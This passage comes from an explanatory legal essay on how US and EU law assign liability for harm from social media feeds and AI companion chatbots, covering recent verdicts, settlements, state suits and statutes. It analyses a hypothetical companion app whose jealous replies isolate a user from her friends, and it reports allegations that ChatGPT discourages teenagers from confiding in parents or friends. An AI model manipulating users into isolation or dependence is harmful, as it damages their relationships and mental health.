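| Unfair or deceptive practices | Varies by state, but rarely an intent to deceive | Any team that misled users about its app |
| Punitive damages in California | Intent to injure, or conscious disregard of people's safety | Isolating and resigned, and perhaps incurious |

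All these claims are difficult for someone who has lost only her friends. Courts readily compensate physical injuries and sometimes psychiatric illness, but losing friends is usually neither. If the woman never became ill, she might have no claim for compensation even against the isolating team.

In a few states, including North Carolina, people can sue an outsider who wrongfully broke up their marriage, under an old type of claim called "alienation of affections." The claim doesn't apply to friendships, and most states have abolished it.

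### The Los Angeles verdict

The most important verdict so far concerns feeds and video, not chatbots. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had addicted her and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

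Kaley's lawyers had to prove negligence because Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected strict product liability claims in this group of cases in 2023. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, of which Meta must pay 70% and YouTube 30%. According to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026), jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on the amount and how to divide it. A California civil verdict requires at least nine votes.

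*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury also found that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, for minors and failed to warn adequately. Negligence does not require actual knowledge, so this finding went further than it had to. Finding knowledge also made it easier for the jury to decide that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud." The jury added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

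The companies mostly disputed causation. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said its records showed that she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average. But to prove causation, Kaley only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which it can be even if her home life contributed more.

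Both companies asked for a new trial, partly on the basis of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). She had repeatedly told jurors to ignore the content.

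The verdict may not stand. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. A second Los Angeles trial could have shown whether another jury would agree, but Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled during jury selection in early November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The settlements don't establish that anyone was at fault.

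The Los Angeles jury considered one young woman's mental health and did not decide whether Instagram or YouTube had weakened her friendships. The verdict is therefore better evidence about what the law requires than about whether feeds isolate people.

### Malice without a wish to harm

In California, a finding of malice against Meta and YouTube need not mean that they wanted to hurt children. Under section 3294 of the state's Civil Code, malice covers both conduct "intended by the defendant to cause injury to the plaintiff" and "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".

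The California Supreme Court applied the idea of conscious disregard to a drunk driver in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). It held that someone who knows the danger of driving drunk and does it anyway can be acting with malice, even without wanting to hit anybody. In 1987 California's legislature made malice harder to prove by adding the words "despicable" and "willful" to the definition, but it kept conscious disregard.

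In California, malice can include much of the conduct that falls between wanting to cause harm and causing it by accident. The resigned team knows that its app is causing users to lose friends and leaves it unchanged. A jury could find that this team acted with malice if it thought the team's conduct was despicable and accepted that users' safety was at stake. Whether the incurious team acted with malice is a closer question, because it may not have understood the risk when it decided not to read the logs. The oblivious team did not act with malice, however careless it was, because it was not conscious of any risk.

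The Los Angeles finding therefore does not show that jurors thought either company wanted to injure Kaley. Daily Journal reports that the jury found malice, but the full phrase covers malice, oppression or fraud, so the finding may rest on one of the other two. Oppression, like malice, can rest on conscious disregard, while fraud requires a deliberate lie or concealment.

Two other rules make punitive damages harder to win. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas negligence only has to be proved more likely than not. And when the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct, approved it, or knowingly disregarded it. If a junior analyst knew that a score penalised users' friendships, but the managers who relied on it did not, the company could therefore owe compensation but not punitive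 damages.

### Penalties and repairs in New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The attorney general had sued under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

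State of mind matters twice under the New Mexico act. A deceptive statement must be "knowingly made", but the state's supreme court has interpreted this to include statements that the speaker should have known were misleading. Civil penalties require a wilful violation, and The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports such a finding. A violation can be wilful without being meant to hurt anyone. A company might deliberately mislead parents about safety to gain their children as users, and still hope that the children come to no harm.

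The size of the penalty is also weak evidence of how badly Meta behaved towards any one child. The act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so a $375 million penalty requires at least 75,000 violations.

In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on a separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. He compared the platforms to factories, with psychological harm to children as their pollution. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a programme to deal with the harm (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). Of that, $420 million is for treatment.

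The comparison with pollution fits the idea of forward-looking responsibility, since a factory owner may have to clean up a river even if nobody meant to pollute it. Biedscheid also ordered restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, warnings on its platforms, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. He declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because of Section 230 and the First Amendment. If those algorithms cause some of the harm, the order leaves that cause in place. Meta said it would appeal.

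Most other states settled in August, in a deal covering 48 states. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to add default time limits for teenagers, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient, and New Mexico already had its own case. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge has since approved the part of the deal covering the 29 states that sued in federal court.

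### Suits against chatbot companies

No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable at trial for making a user lonely, dependent or mentally ill. Biedscheid's order restricts Meta's chatbots, but the case was about harm from its social media platforms.

The most informative ruling on AI companions came early in Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died after becoming attached to a Character.AI persona. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive practices. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

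Conway held that Character.AI's app could count as a product, so far as the alleged defects were in the app's design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. That made strict product liability possible, a theory Kuhl had rejected for social media. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let claims that didn't require intent proceed. The dismissed claim didn't necessarily fail for lack of intent, because reckless conduct can also support it and the conduct must be outrageous by a very demanding standard.

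Garcia's case never reached a jury. Court filings in January 2026 disclosed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer.

Bankruptcy makes it harder to determine who must repair the harm. It automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must share whatever money is left. A court can also let a buyer take over an app without taking on the company's old debts. The new owner might then have to make the characters safer without owing anything to the people already harmed.

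On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and preys on vulnerable people while seeming compassionate. Arizona's allegation is the closest to the complaint about AI companions. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

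No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and reminds people to take breaks, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Even if that average is accurate, a few teenagers could still be confiding in ChatGPT for hours.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the states' charge of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct" in its headline. Under Arizona's consumer fraud law, a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was of a prohibited kind, so a careless company could meet the definition without any bad intent. The law also applies whether or not anyone has been misled or damaged, so Arizona may not have to prove that a particular teenager stopped talking to friends.

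In November, California also sued OpenAI, but over a cyberattack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and does not suggest that OpenAI wanted it. Its claims of unfair competition and public nuisance could also apply to a company that makes AI companions.

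### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act deals with intent more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the following conditions are also met:

- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
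- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. Under Recital 29, which helps courts interpret the ban, the company also need not have intended significant harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulative practice. Under the same recital, however, courts should not presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee.

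This is hard to apply to the jealous companion. The isolating team's technique was purposefully manipulative, but the oblivious team could argue that its technique had no purpose, whatever its effect. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the word "purposefully" more broadly, allowing that a system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and judges may interpret the word more narrowly.

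The harm threshold may be a bigger obstacle. One missed dinner is not significant harm, but the recital counts harm that accumulates over time, including psychological harm, so a year of lost friendships followed by depression might qualify. A regulator would still have to show that the app's replies caused the harm. If the woman knew exactly what the app was doing and stayed home anyway, the company could also argue that she made an informed decision.

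A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either an objective or an effect is again enough, and this ban does not mention purposeful techniques. It would protect a lonely 13-year-old more than a lonely adult, because loneliness alone may not count as a "specific social or economic situation".

Intent becomes relevant again when a regulator sets the fine, because the regulator must consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The isolating and oblivious teams might both break the rule, but the isolating team should expect a larger fine.

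The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give people another way to seek compensation. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of fault. The damage it covers includes "medically recognised" harm to psychological health, so someone who became clinically depressed could have a claim, but losing friends would not be enough on its own.

### Rules written for companions

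California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots without mentioning motive. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. It must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

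The law would do little to protect the woman in the hypothetical case, because the app could truthfully tell her that it was AI and then send her sulky messages about Friday. An earlier version of the bill addressed the problem more directly. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement through methods such as giving rewards at unpredictable times. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

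New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires reminders for adults as well. The rules are easy to enforce because reminders are easy to check, but many people who confide in chatbots already know they are talking to software.

A second California law, Assembly Bill 316, has also been in force since January 2026 and may matter more in court. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A companion company therefore could not escape liability just because its chatbot learned the jealous replies without being told to. It could still argue that the replies caused no harm, or that nobody could have foreseen them.

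### The case for requiring intent

Some of the best arguments for requiring intent concern speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, either for a defective product or for failing to check the book. It worried that publishers would become too cautious if they were liable for every dangerous error.

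In the Los Angeles case, Kuhl could separate endless scrolling from the videos people scrolled through, but a companion's jealous reply is much harder to separate from its content because the reply consists of words. Making companies liable for every harmful reply would push them to produce bland chatbots that refuse to discuss grief, sex or quarrels. A court could instead base liability on a company's choice to reward long conversations and its failure to test what that reward produced. It could judge that conduct without deciding which sentences a chatbot may write.

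US law does not usually require a wish to harm, even where speech is well protected. Public officials who sue for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals can often win by proving negligence. If companion companies had the protection newspapers have when writing about politicians, the isolating and resigned teams would still risk liability, because they knew what effect their replies were having.

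Proving causation is a more practical difficulty. Suppose a companion app has ten million users, 5% of whom would lose a close friend over six months anyway, and the app's jealous replies raise this to 5.5%. The app has then caused 50,000 people to lose a friend, but 500,000 others would have lost one without it. On these figures alone, there is only about a one-in-eleven chance that the app caused any given person's loss, so none of the 550,000 could show that it was more likely than not the cause.

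Requiring intent would not make it easier to prove that an AI companion harmed a particular user, since a team that set out to isolate users could cause the same pattern of harm as one that did not. Chat logs might help individual users by showing that they cancelled dinner right after the companion sent a jealous reply. When effects are small but widespread, a regulator is better placed than a private plaintiff because it can act on the total harm without identifying each person affected.

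Critics also fear that liability will discourage useful products. The Los Angeles award is trivial for Meta, but Sunil counts more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts alone. If every one ended in a $6 million award, the total would be nearly $20 billion. A small company could not survive a tiny fraction of that, so it might drop its most vulnerable users even if its app helped most of them. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. This protected some teenagers from harm but took a source of comfort away from others.

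The objection is strongest against strict liability, under which a company can be liable however careful it was. It is weaker against negligence, because courts can weigh a product's benefits and the burden of precautions when deciding what reasonable care requires. A company that tested its companion for jealous replies, fixed what it found and kept checking would have a good defence. If the law required intent instead, a company would be safest not running the test.
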